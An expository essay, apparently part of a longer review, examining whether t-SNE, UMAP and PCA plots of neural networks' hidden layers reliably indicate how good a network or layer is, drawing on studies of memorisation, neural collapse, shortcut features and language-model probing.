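In the closest larger study, *Does the Layout Really Matter?* (Grossmann, Bernard and colleagues, 2021), 72 crowdworkers estimated a classifier's accuracy from a UMAP layout of 400 images from four classes. The layout showed each image with a coloured border for its predicted class, and the workers could zoom in to check the predictions. Each worker judged classifiers with target accuracies of 50%, 75% and 100%, on pictures of clothing and of animals.

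The estimates were fairly good. They rose with the true accuracy, although workers underestimated the best classifiers by about 11 points for clothing and 16 for animals. Workers who spent longer on the task made smaller errors.

Grossmann and colleagues varied the layout independently of the classifier's accuracy, from an almost random scatter to tight clumps of a single predicted class. The layout had no significant effect on workers' estimates of accuracy, but with only eight workers for each of the nine layouts, the study could have missed a moderate effect. There was weak evidence of one. Workers underestimated accuracy by 1.6 points on average when the images grouped most strongly by their own features, and by 6 to 8 points when they grouped less strongly (p = 0.087).

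The workers probably succeeded by comparing individual images with their predicted labels, which an ordinary hidden-layer plot does not allow. The study therefore shows that people can judge accuracy when they can see the predictions, but not that they can judge it from the arrangement of the points.

Other studies ask people to judge the projections themselves. *Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent* (2026) had a four-way design much like that of Draganov and Dohn. In each of 18 cases, four experts on dimensionality reduction ranked four uncaptioned plots of the same data. As a control, the researchers made one plot with plausible but wrong settings, and it came last on every criterion in every case. So experts can consistently pick the worst of four plots when the fault lies in the plot. But the criteria were visual, such as cluster separation, so the experts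 did not have to infer anything about a network, whereas the coworkers in Draganov and Dohn's test had to infer an accuracy that the plots may not have reflected.

Expertise might help in that task, but the evidence is indirect. *DumbleDR* (2021), a study of how people choose between projections, describes an earlier experiment in which experts and novices selected two good plots and a bad one from a set of nine. Preferences varied widely. Experts agreed with one another more than novices did, but that doesn't necessarily make their judgements better predictions of accuracy. In *Model Literacy* (2026), a questionnaire on reading scatterplots, participants correctly answered 71% of the questions about how t-SNE works, so misunderstandings of the method are fairly common. Practitioners also seem to have little experience comparing plots from several models. In interviews for *Emblaze* (2022),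 a tool for such comparisons, one practitioner called the existing approaches "very rudimentary", and most compared versions of a model only by overall accuracy.

### A weak network with a good layer

Defenders of hidden-layer plots can object that Draganov and Dohn scored their viewers against the wrong quantity. The 72% figure is the accuracy of the whole network, but the plots show only its last convolutional layer. In the standard VGG11, three fully connected layers follow that layer. Perhaps the convolutional layer separated the digits well at all four points, and the later layers had not yet learned to use that separation. In that case the plots would have shown the layer accurately and misled viewers only about the network as a whole.

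We can write the network as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the part up to the plotted layer and g is the rest. The plot depends only on φ, but accuracy depends on both. If a network correctly classifies 90% of the examples of each digit and someone swaps its output scores for 3 and 8, the network will misclassify almost all 3s and 8s. Its accuracy will fall to about 72%, but every hidden-layer plot will stay the same.

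Similar gaps occur in real networks. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained networks on data with some labels randomly changed. Such networks can memorise the wrong labels and then do badly on new, correctly labelled examples. To test each layer separately, they used PCA to find the main directions of each class's activations, then assigned each test input to the class whose directions it matched most closely. With one exception, at least one layer of each network gave clearly better test accuracy than the network itself. In a simple network trained on MNIST, a layer's accuracy was up to 2.6 times the network's, even though the class directions came from the same corrupted labels.

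In a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) replaced the output weights of such networks with one direction per class, calculated from the last hidden layer. In most cases, making this change in the later part of training immediately raised test accuracy. The activations of the last hidden layer did not change, so no plot of that layer could have shown the improvement.

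These networks were weak because they had memorised wrong labels, whereas VGG11 was weak because it was still learning. The evidence on early training supports the objection less. Ketha and Ramaswamy found that before training, the networks performed at chance but their layers did clearly better. Once training began, however, the two accuracies rose at similar rates in most of the models and nearly coincided. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) similarly reports that the linear separability of each hidden layer rose with accuracy during training, and that the two fluctuated at about the same times.

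Later layers also usually add to class separation. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), found that linear separability increased with each layer. A network that classifies much worse than a probe on one of its earlier layers would not fit this pattern. In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues found that the first layers of sufficiently deep image classifiers make the classes linearly separable, while the later layers compress the result and barely affect performance. This split appears early in training. If the last convolutional layer of VGG11 was already one of these later layers, a linear probe on it would have scored about as well as the network, and therefore only about 72% in the weak column.

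But these measurements may be too infrequent to settle the matter. Early in training, Ketha and Ramaswamy tested their networks after every second pass through the data. A network can exceed 90% accuracy on MNIST within the first pass, so they could have missed a short period in which the later layers lagged behind. A low learning rate, like the one Draganov and Dohn used, would make such a period last longer.

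The 50% success rate does not show whether the plotted layer itself was weaker in the weak column. A linear probe on that layer would largely decide this, but Draganov and Dohn do not report one. If the probe had scored well above 90% at all four points, the layer would have differed too little for viewers to find much. If it had scored close to 72% in the weak column, viewers who chose another column would have missed a real weakness in the layer.

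### Which claims the test weakens

The comparison does not refute the claim that a layer has some class structure. A network that classifies 72% of digits correctly must have plenty of class information in its last convolutional layer, since the later layers get no other input. Any separate groups in the plot of that layer may well have been real.

This comparison most weakens the claim that the network with the cleaner plot is the better one. About half of the viewers ranked a network with more than 90% accuracy below one with 72%. For someone choosing between networks, it doesn't matter whether the projection, the viewer or the later layers caused the error. The comparison didn't test whether the layer with the cleaner plot has the better features, which would require a probe.

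The result also counts against the claim that a single plot shows how good a network is. Viewers often missed the weaker network even though they had three other columns for comparison, had plots from two methods, and knew that one column was worse than the rest. A reader looking at a single plot in a paper has none of these aids.

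## How a weak layer can look well separated

A plot could reproduce a layer perfectly and still make a poor network look good. The classes may already have been far apart in the input. The network may have separated only the inputs in its training set, or it may have separated the classes by a feature that has nothing to do with them. In each case the groups exist in the layer, but they don't show that its features are good.

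### Classes that are separate in the raw data

Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how much class separation appears in a plot before any learning. They ran t-SNE on three versions of 2,000 random MNIST test images: the 784 raw pixel values, the last hidden layer's activations in a network with random initial weights, and the same layer's activations after 100 passes through the training data. The network was a multilayer perceptron, a stack of densely connected layers, with 1,000 neurons in each of its four hidden layers. They scored each plot by its neighbourhood hit with k = 6.

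The plots of the raw pixels and the untrained layer looked about equally well separated, although Rauber and colleagues had thought it reasonable to expect a much poorer plot from the untrained network. The raw pixels scored 89.12% and the untrained layer 83.78%. Training raised the layer's score to 98.36%.

They also plotted networks for two harder collections, SVHN (house numbers cut from photographs) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles). They used a convolutional network for these as well. The last column gives each trained network's accuracy on the full test set.

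| Test images | Plotted data | Neighbourhood hit | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raw pixels | 89.12% | – |
| MNIST | Perceptron, last hidden layer, untrained | 83.78% | – |
| MNIST | Perceptron, last hidden layer, trained | 98.36% | 98.52% |
| SVHN | Perceptron, last hidden layer, untrained | 20.94% | – |
| SVHN | Perceptron, first hidden layer, trained | 52.78% | 77.38% |
| SVHN | Perceptron, last hidden layer, trained | 67.00% | 77.38% |
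| SVHN | Convolutional, last hidden layer, trained | 85.02% | 93.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, last hidden layer, trained | 53.43% | 79.19% |

The untrained MNIST layer scored almost as high as the trained convolutional layer for SVHN, and 30 points higher than the trained layer for CIFAR-10. Yet Ketha and Ramaswamy found that a network with random weights classifies at about chance. This is because its output layer has not learned which group belongs to which digit.

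The same score can therefore reflect very different amounts of learning. With ten equally common classes, chance would give a neighbourhood hit of 10%. On MNIST, the untrained perceptron already achieves about 84% of the trained network's gain over chance. On SVHN it achieves about 19%, so most of the separation in the trained network's plot comes from training. Rauber and colleagues give no raw-pixel score for SVHN or CIFAR-10, and no untrained score for CIFAR-10.

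They conclude that clear visual separation "surely implies an easy classification task". Even if that is right, the task may be easy because of the inputs rather than anything the network does to them.

A single class can also be easy to separate. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, plotted test images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, at 16 depths of a 177-layer network. Trousers already stood well apart at layer 17, while T-shirts, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts separated only towards the very end. A distinct trouser group is therefore poor evidence that the later layers are good. The early separation is weaker evidence that trousers are easy to separate in the raw images, because the network started from weights trained on ImageNet and had learned useful features before it saw any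 Fashion-MNIST images.

### Why random layers keep neighbours together

A layer with random weights computes many random weighted sums of its input, and similar inputs get similar sums. Two different inputs may happen to get nearly the same value for one sum, but over a thousand sums these coincidences average out. Many layers then apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. This removes at least half of the squared distance between two inputs, whether they are close together or far apart.

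Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, turned this idea into a theorem, and Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, corrected a sign error in it. Let x and y be two inputs with an angle θ between them, M the table of random weights, suitably scaled, and ρ the ReLU. In a wide enough layer, the corrected theorem gives, with high probability,

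‖ρ(Mx) − ρ(My)‖² ≈ ½‖x − y‖² − ‖x‖‖y‖ψ(θ), where ψ(θ) = (sin θ − θ cos θ) / π

The right-hand side always lies between a quarter and a half of the original squared distance.

For example, two inputs of length 1 that are 30° apart have a squared distance of 0.27, which the layer reduces to about 0.12. At 90°, the squared distance falls from 2 to about 0.68. The closer pair stays closer, and this holds for all inputs of equal length, because the squared distance after the layer is then 1 − cos θ − ψ(θ), whose derivative, sin θ (1 − θ/π), is positive at every angle between 0° and 180°. Each input therefore keeps the same ranking of neighbours, apart from random error. The outputs also have nearly equal lengths, so the same argument applies to the next random layer.

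If the inputs differ in length, some neighbours can change order by distance, but only those at similar distances. An input more than 1.41 times as far away as another will still be farther away after the layer. The overall shrinkage does not affect a t-SNE plot, because t-SNE's affinities do not depend on scale.

The sign error matters for what a random layer can be said to do. Giryes and colleagues had concluded that distances shrink most between inputs at small angles. Inputs of the same class tend to be at smaller angles than inputs of different classes, so random layers would have pulled each class together without any training. In the corrected version, distances shrink most at large angles, which if anything brings different classes closer. Rauber and colleagues' drop from 89.12% for the pixels to 83.78% for the untrained layer fits the correction, although one plot of each cannot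 establish the cause. (They also drew their initial weights from a uniform distribution, not a Gaussian one, which should make little difference in layers this wide.)

So the separation in an untrained layer comes entirely from its input. This explains the low SVHN score, since house numbers vary in colour, lighting and background, and two photographs of the same digit may have little in common pixel by pixel.

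Ten clear groups in a plot of MNIST are not evidence of learning, because an untrained network would produce nearly the same groups. Only the gain over the raw pixels or the untrained layer can count as evidence, and with Rauber and colleagues' baselines, that gain can be at most 11 to 16 points.

On harder data, training can visibly change the plot of a layer. *Rethinking Hebbian Principle* (2025), which trains three convolutional layers without labels, includes t-SNE plots of CIFAR-10 before and after training. Distinct clusters begin to emerge only after training, mainly for vehicles, while birds, cats, deer and horses still overlap considerably. Both sets of plots used the same images, so the change must come from the method rather than the data.

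### Training points and memorised labels

Even on a difficult dataset, a weak layer can look well separated if the plotted points come from the training set. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label, so nothing learned from the labels could apply to new images. They trained several standard networks on these labels without changing the settings. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on test images, which is about chance for ten classes. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images, but 85.75% on test images. On ImageNet, a larger version reproduced over 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

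If a network with a linear output layer reaches 100% training accuracy, its last hidden layer must separate the training points linearly by label, even if the labels are meaningless. The classes may still not form visible groups in a t-SNE or UMAP plot, because a flat boundary can separate two classes whose points lie close together on either side of it, and both methods would draw those points as neighbours.

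Late training tends to produce the groups as well. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network has stopped making errors on its training set. The loss is still above zero at that point, so the weights keep changing. Across seven image collections and three families of networks, they found that the last hidden layer's training activations moved towards a simple arrangement, which they call neural collapse:

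- The variation within each class shrinks towards zero, so all training inputs of a class end up at nearly the same point, the class mean.
- The class means become equally distant from one another and as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the directions from the overall centre to any two class means form an angle of about 96°.
- The output layer's weights line up with the class means, and the network in effect assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

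A t-SNE or UMAP plot of such activations could hardly fail to show tight, separate groups.

Neural collapse can occur even when the labels are random. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) repeated the random-label experiment on CIFAR-10 with networks of different widths and measured the collapse directly. Wider networks made fewer training errors and collapsed further, and sufficiently wide networks memorised every label. A plot of the training points from those networks, coloured by the random labels, would show ten groups, although the networks would be useless for classifying new images.

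Papyan and colleagues nevertheless list better generalisation among the benefits of collapse, because test error kept falling while their networks collapsed. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) still gives this link as one reason why collapse matters. But further training may improve a network for reasons other than the collapse that accompanies it. Zhu and colleagues trained the same type of network with three optimisation algorithms, and all three versions collapsed, but their test accuracies differed notably. They point out that infinitely many networks can produce identical activations for the training set and different ones for all other inputs.

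Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, tested whether new inputs collapse too. They measured the ratio

V = mean ‖h(x) − μ_class‖² / mean ‖μ_class − μ‖²

where h(x) is an input's activations in the last hidden layer, μ_class is the mean for its class, and μ is the average of the class means. The ratio approaches zero as each class shrinks to a point. On five image collections, it fell much lower for training images than for test images, and the test images did not collapse in any setting.

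Hui and colleagues trained the same network on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and stopped each run at the same very low training loss. With more training images, the network generalised better and the test images formed tighter classes, but the training images formed looser ones. Ranking the networks by plots of their training images would therefore probably have put them in the wrong order, with the one trained on the least data first. Hui and colleagues expect that with unlimited training the training images would collapse completely in every case. The plots would then look equally good for all the networks.

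Collapse can also remove information that later tasks need, much as Kornblith and colleagues found for wide class separation. Hui and colleagues trained a network to tell animals from objects, saved it at several stages, and retrained each version to recognise eight specific kinds of animals and vehicles. Versions that were more collapsed before retraining reached lower final accuracy. A version of the experiment with odd and even digits gave the same result.

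How much the choice of points matters depends on how far the network has memorised its training set. Rauber and colleagues compared both kinds of plot for SVHN:

| Trained network | Neighbourhood hit, training images | Neighbourhood hit, test images |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 71.43% | 67.00% |
| Convolutional | 93.83% | 85.02% |

The gaps are moderate, and the convolutional network generalised well, with 93.76% accuracy on test images. Even so, only 6% of neighbours were in the wrong class in its training plot, compared with 15% in its test plot. The perceptron misclassified about a fifth of its training images, so it had memorised less, and its training plot had less of an advantage over its test plot. Networks that see each example at most once, as some large models do, will not show training collapse.

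Rauber and colleagues suggest comparing the plots for training and test images, since clear groups in the first and poor ones in the second may indicate poor generalisation. They also found two training images of a 7 that the convolutional network classified correctly although their points lay among the 1s. They suspected that the network had learned to classify these two images correctly despite how it represented them, and that it might misclassify similar new ones.

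An early layer can separate the classes in its training data without separating them in new data. In Hoyt and Owen's CIFAR-10 network, a linear probe reached 100% accuracy on training images by layer 18, but its accuracy on test images kept rising until layer 30. In the t-SNE plot of test images at layer 18, the classes did not form separate clusters. The probe may account for some of the gap between training and test accuracy, because a linear classifier can memorise labels when a layer has many more activations than there are training examples.

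### Separation by an incidental feature

A plot of test images rules out memorisation as the source of the groups, but it does not show which feature separates them. In Rauber and colleagues' SVHN plots, most digits formed two clusters, dark digits on a light background and light digits on a dark one. This incidental feature was harmless because both kinds of image occurred in every class, and it was useful to know about. When Rauber and colleagues reduced the images to their edges, the double clusters disappeared and the perceptron's accuracy rose by about four percentage points.

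An incidental feature is misleading when it correlates with the class. Such a feature is called a shortcut. If all photographs of cows show grass and all photographs of camels show sand, a network can separate the two by background alone. A plot of its hidden layer will then show the classes well separated for both training and test images, because both come from the same collection, but the network will fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

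de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, documented how strongly an incidental feature can organise a layer. They examined ten models that convert microscope images of tissue into lists of numbers for use in diagnosis. Hospitals stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, which says nothing about the patient. The researchers assembled 2,000 image patches from five cancer types and five medical centres, with each cancer type coming from several centres. They ran t-SNE once per model and coloured the same points twice, first by cancer type and then by centre.

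The plots showed some grouping when coloured by cancer type, but most showed more when coloured by centre. For a model called Phikon-v2, the points clustered almost perfectly by centre. This pattern was also present in the layer itself, where a linear classifier predicted the centre from the model's activations with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%.

For each patch's 50 nearest neighbours in the layer, De Jong and colleagues also divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. The ratio was 0.74 for Phikon-v2, and only one of the ten models, Virchow2, had a ratio above 1 (1.2). The preference for the centre led directly to errors. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 assigned a patch to the wrong cancer type, the closest neighbours responsible for the error came from the patch's own centre in more than 95% of cases. If the centre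 had made no difference, the figure would have been 20%.

If each cancer type had come from a different hospital, the same Phikon-v2 layer would have given a plot with almost perfect separation by cancer type, and colouring the points by hospital would have looked identical. De Jong and colleagues could expose this problem only because their collection mixed cancer types and hospitals. They didn't test the models on hospitals outside the collection, so we don't know how much accuracy would drop there, but they doubt that the high scores for cancer type would hold at other hospitals.

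In some collections, the class and the source coincide. *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (2020) points out that most early papers took all their COVID-19 images from a single dataset and their other images from elsewhere, so a network could score well by recognising the dataset. To test for this, the researchers blacked out the centre of each X-ray, where the lungs are, and trained a network to identify the source from what remained. They recommend such a baseline for every result on these data.

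People usually read these plots without considering that the model may have separated the classes using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one collection of data but may not elsewhere. *Explainable COVID-19 Detection Using Chest CT Scans and Deep Learning* (2020) shows t-SNE plots of training and test scans in two well-separated clusters and concludes that the model has "good generalization capabilities". The similarity of the two sets is evidence against memorisation. It is little evidence of how the model would perform on scans from other hospitals, because any shortcut in the collection would be present in both sets. There is no sign that this model used one.

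Changing the data can increase the separation between classes even when the layer stays the same. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the activations of a fixed network that had already been trained on mammograms. Their main dataset came from a Canadian screening programme in which 149 of 5,997 examinations were suspicious. To provide more positive examples, they added cancer cases from two outside datasets. All the normal images still came from the Canadian programme, so any sign of an outside source predicted the positive label.

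A linear classifier on the same activations could tell the three datasets apart almost perfectly, even though all the images had been prepared the same way. In a plot of the enlarged training set, many positive cases would therefore probably have appeared far from the normal ones. But training on the enlarged set made the classifier worse at screening. Its score on a fixed set of Canadian test images fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

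The shortcut probably doesn't explain the whole decline. A classifier that relied entirely on the source would have recognised outside cancer cases easily, but the gains were modest on test sets that included such cases, and no mixture of datasets beat the original 0.737. The outside cases also differed medically from the Canadian ones, since they were mostly clear cancers, while suspicious findings in screening are often subtle.

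## How a good layer can look mixed

A layer can separate two classes almost perfectly even when their colours mix in the plot. A linear probe needs only one direction along which the classes differ reliably. t-SNE and UMAP start from distances, to which every direction contributes, so hundreds of irrelevant directions can obscure the difference along the useful one.

### One useful direction among 768

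Suppose a layer has 768 activations, as in the standard version of the language model BERT, and two classes differ in only one of them. That activation averages +3 in one class and −3 in the other. Within each class, all 768 activations vary randomly and independently from input to input, with a standard deviation of 1.

A linear rule that checks only the sign of the useful activation is right 99.9% of the time. It fails only when random variation pushes an input more than three standard deviations towards the other class.

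Distances barely reflect the class. For two inputs of the same class, the squared difference in each activation averages 2, so the squared distance averages 768 × 2 = 1,536. For inputs of different classes, the gap of 6 in the useful activation adds 36, raising the average to 1,572. But the standard deviation of the squared distances is about 78, more than twice the difference between the averages. In about 36% of cases, an input is closer to a random member of the other class than to a random member of its own.

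If the layer had only two activations, the useful one and one other, the average squared distance would be 4 within a class and 40 between classes, and the classes would form two obvious clusters. The other 766 activations add 1,532 to both distances. *Classes are not Clusters* (Jeon, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) describes the general effect: as the number of dimensions grows, the average distance between points increases while the variation in distances stays about the same, so the differences become negligible by comparison.

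A t-SNE or UMAP plot of this layer would still partly separate the classes. Both methods rely on each input's nearest neighbours, where the slight tendency of same-class inputs to be closer has a larger effect. With 1,000 inputs per class, about 80% of an input's 15 nearest neighbours would share its class. The plot would probably show one continuous cloud, with a different colour dominating each side and the two mixing in the middle. PCA would show the two classes clearly, because the useful activation has a variance of 10 and each of the others has a variance of 1.

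Changing only the irrelevant activations can make all three methods fail to show the classes. Suppose the other 767 activations have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. The linear rule does not use them, so it remains 99.9% accurate. The average squared distances rise to 13,808 within a class and 13,844 between classes, with a standard deviation of about 700, and only about 54% of an input's 15 nearest neighbours share its class. PCA now fails as well, because the useful direction has a variance of 10, barely more than the variance of 9 in the other directions. A linear probe can still find the useful direction because it is trained with the labels, but with a limited number of training examples it would find it only approximately and score a little below 99.9%.

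*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) proves that t-SNE displays the clusters in some standard models of clustered data. The clusters need not be far apart relative to their size. In the paper's illustration, there are ten groups whose centres lie half a radius apart. The classes in the 768-activation example are closer still. Inputs typically lie about 28 from the centre of their class, so the two centres are about 0.2 radii apart. With the noisier activations, they are 0.07 radii apart.

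### Sentence properties in BERT

Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022), in *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, found accurate classification without visible clusters in real language models. They studied BERT, a multilingual version of BERT, and GPT-2, an early text generator. Each has 12 layers with 768 activations. For each layer, they trained a small classifier to recognise three properties of sentences:

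- **Ambiguity:** They compared 461 image captions that contain an ambiguous verb with 461 random captions from the same collection.
- **Complexity:** Twenty people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7. The researchers counted sentences below the average as simple and the others as complex, which gave 592 English and 551 Italian sentences of each kind.
- **Grammaticality:** One dataset contains single sentences that annotators had judged acceptable or unacceptable. The other, BLiMP, contains pairs in which one sentence has a specific error, such as "Aaron appeared the glass".

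The classifier had its own hidden layer of 100 units, so high accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that a linear probe could decode it.

As a baseline, Bhattacharya and colleagues trained a classifier on TF-IDF features, which count the words in a sentence, give more weight to rarer ones, and ignore word order and context. The researchers point out that an accuracy of 65% would be a false positive if the baseline reached 70%, even though guessing gives only 50%.

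Comparing the classifiers with word counts changed the conclusion for two of the three properties. Classifiers detected ambiguity more often than chance, but word counts did about as well. For BERT's first layer, the classifier scored 58% and word counts 66%. Some of the most predictive words were simple ones such as "man" and "woman", which can resolve an ambiguity by showing who is meant, so a classifier could detect part of the property from vocabulary alone. Word counts were close to perfect on many of the BLiMP tasks, because the sentences follow templates and certain words appear mainly in the faulty version. In 7 of the 26 tasks on syntax, word counts were not accurate, and BERT's accuracy rose steeply after the second or third layer.

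For complexity, the language models beat the baseline at almost every layer. But the classifier may have relied on sentence length rather than complexity, since the complex English sentences averaged about 25 words and the simple ones 14.

Bhattacharya and colleagues then made t-SNE plots of several of these cases. Some cases had clear clusters and high accuracy, and some had neither. Others had high accuracy but no visible clusters, so someone looking only at the plot would have missed a property that the classifier detected well. They advise training a probe before looking for clusters. They also suspect that plots without clusters often go unpublished, which would make t-SNE appear more reliable than it is. Their examples show that a layer can look mixed even when a classifier trained on it is accurate, but they don't establish how often this happens.

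### Can clear clusters go with low accuracy?

The study describes clear clusters with low accuracy as impossible if the classifier is properly trained. It argues that classes that form clusters are linearly separable, so a classifier must be able to tell them apart. Whether this is right depends on what the clusters have to match.

A plot can show clusters even when classification accuracy is low. One of the study's plots shows two distinct clusters that do not correspond to the two classes. The points separated by some other property, as the house numbers in Rauber and colleagues' plots separated into dark and light digits. A classifier for the property of interest might then do no better than chance.

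If the clusters match the labels, the claim is nearly correct. Standard t-SNE and UMAP never use the labels, so any false groups they create could match the labels only by chance. If the two colours fill separate clusters, the activations of those points must contain information about the class, and a sufficiently flexible classifier could use it.

A linear probe may not be flexible enough to separate classes that form pure clusters in a plot. If four clusters sit at the corners of a square, with one class at two opposite corners and the other class at the remaining two, a plot would show four pure clusters, but no straight line can put more than three of them on the correct side. The classifier of Bhattacharya and colleagues could separate these classes because it has a hidden layer. A linear probe could do so only if the four centres did not lie in one plane, which is possible in a high-dimensional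 layer but not guaranteed.

The claim also assumes that the plot and the accuracy refer to the same points. A network that has memorised its training set can show clear clusters for training inputs and have low accuracy on new ones. Choosing which points to plot can also produce clear clusters despite low accuracy, as Bhattacharya and colleagues demonstrated with the ambiguity data on which their classifier reached only 58%. They used the two most distant sentences of opposite classes as end points. From each class, they kept the sentences closest to their own end point and those farthest from the opposite one. t-SNE visibly separated the two classes in the remaining half of the data, which it would not have done with a random half.

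Researchers can make such a selection unintentionally. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) asked language models to name the emotion in short online comments, then mapped how the activations for different emotions relate. They measured how separable two emotions were using only the comments that the model had labelled correctly, about 19% of them for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Mistral-7B. The maps may therefore overstate how well the models separate emotions in the other comments.

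### When classes and clusters differ

Labels often come from outside the data, for example from human annotators, and Jeon, Kuo and colleagues point out that such labels may have little to do with the features that organise the data. A class can therefore form several clusters or share one with other classes, although viewers usually expect one cluster per class.

A class is especially likely to split if its label covers unrelated things. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) examines a dataset whose "abnormal" class forms two dense regions in a t-SNE plot. PCA shows one large dense region and two smaller ones. Inputs can be abnormal in different ways, so there is little reason to expect them to resemble one another. A layer that keeps different kinds of abnormality apart may be more useful than one that merges them.

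Several classes can also lie within one cluster. In one example from *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025), the data have six labels but may form only three groups, with three classes mixed in one, two in another, and the last relatively separate. The projection reflects how the labels lie in the data, though a viewer who expected six clusters might blame the projection.

Classes that share a cluster may overlap, in which case no classifier can fully separate them, or they may be what Jeon, Kuo and colleagues call "separable but adjacent". Adjacent classes meet at a boundary with no gap between them. We should expect this when a label divides a continuous scale, as with the complexity ratings in the BERT study. Sentences rated just below the average hardly differ from those just above it, so if a layer ordered all sentences perfectly by complexity, its plot would show a gradual change of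 colour and no gap. A linear probe could still place the boundary correctly.

A classifier can do fairly well on classes that look scattered in a t-SNE plot. *iGAiVA* (2024), which presents a tool for improving text classifiers, includes a t-SNE plot of messages from an IT support system. One class forms many small clusters and another is widely scattered, yet the classifier classifies both fairly well. The researchers conclude that it must have learned useful features that the plot does not capture.

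The mismatch also affects how researchers choose between projections. They often compute a score such as the silhouette score on each plot, using the class labels as groups, and prefer the projection with the highest score. If two classes overlap in the layer, a projection that shows the overlap gets a lower score than one that pulls the classes apart. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues confirmed this bias in an experiment with data whose classes did not match clusters. They propose comparing the separation of each pair of classes in the plot with their separation in the original data, and counting both too little and too much separation as distortion.

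### Plots of language models' hidden states

In plots of language models, the colours often show properties that the model was not explicitly trained to classify, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers use these plots to support claims about what a model knows or how it reaches its answers, which go beyond saying that a layer has some class structure.

#### Digits and carries

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used UMAP to study how the language model Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. They took the 2,560 activations of the final layer just before the model wrote the fifth digit of its answer. The points formed ten groups, one for each value of the digit the model was about to write. Each group contained three strands, one for each carry (0, 1 or 2) from the columns to the right. Most errors lay between groups or between strands.

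The ten groups are almost inevitable because the model picks the digit whose output vector best matches these activations. Inputs that lead to different digits must therefore lie in different regions. The strands are more informative, because the model could have chosen the digit without keeping the carry readable in its final layer. A linear probe identified the carry with 96.84% accuracy.

PCA showed the ten groups but not the strands. Its two axes covered only 18% of the variance. t-SNE did show the strands, and Wen and colleagues take this agreement with UMAP as strong evidence that the strands are real. But both methods are designed to preserve nearest neighbours, so they could make the same errors. Distances in the full 2,560-dimensional layer provide better support. For most of the strands, these distances showed the same gradual ordering by how close the columns to the right came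 to producing another carry.

The layer also contains information that is not visible in its largest groups. When the model writes a wrong digit, the point usually lies in or near the group for that digit, so some points would appear in the wrong group if coloured by the correct digit. A linear probe still identified the correct digit with 94.85% accuracy. This figure combines the model's right and wrong answers, so it does not show how often the probe is right when the model is wrong. In a separate test, Wen and colleagues replaced the model's digits with those from a probe for the correct digit. This corrected about 32% of the wrong digits and made about 2% of the right ones wrong. The layer therefore has information about the correct digit for some of the errors, though apparently a minority.

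#### True and false answers

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) plotted activations for true and false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Aiersilan reports that the two kinds of answer formed "distinct clusters" in the t-SNE plots and takes this as confirmation of a "genuine geometric separation". The data support the claim that the layer's activations differ between true and false answers. PCA plots also showed the separation, and a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.914, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe still misclassified 17.5% of the answers.

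It is less clear what the difference represents. The model only read answers that the test supplied, so the plot does not show what happens when a model produces a false answer itself, which is what "hallucination" usually means. The true and false answers may also differ in wording or subject matter. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compares activations for correct and incorrect answers on four multiple-choice tests and finds that they differ more on factual questions than on reasoning questions. One possible explanation it gives is that wrong factual answers often name a different thing, while wrong answers to reasoning questions are often close to the correct answer and similarly worded. If so, the distance between true and false answers partly measures how much their content differs.

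The t-SNE and PCA plots in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) show only partial clustering of hallucinated and well-grounded answers. The paper takes this as support for the claim that hallucination is reflected in the geometry of the hidden states and is not merely an artefact of differences in the output. But the model computes its hidden states from text, so differences in the answers' length, style or topic could produce the same clustering. Ruling this out would require comparing answers matched on such features. The paper's tests of probes on new examples are better evidence that the activations help to detect hallucinations, but they don't show what causes the difference in activations either.

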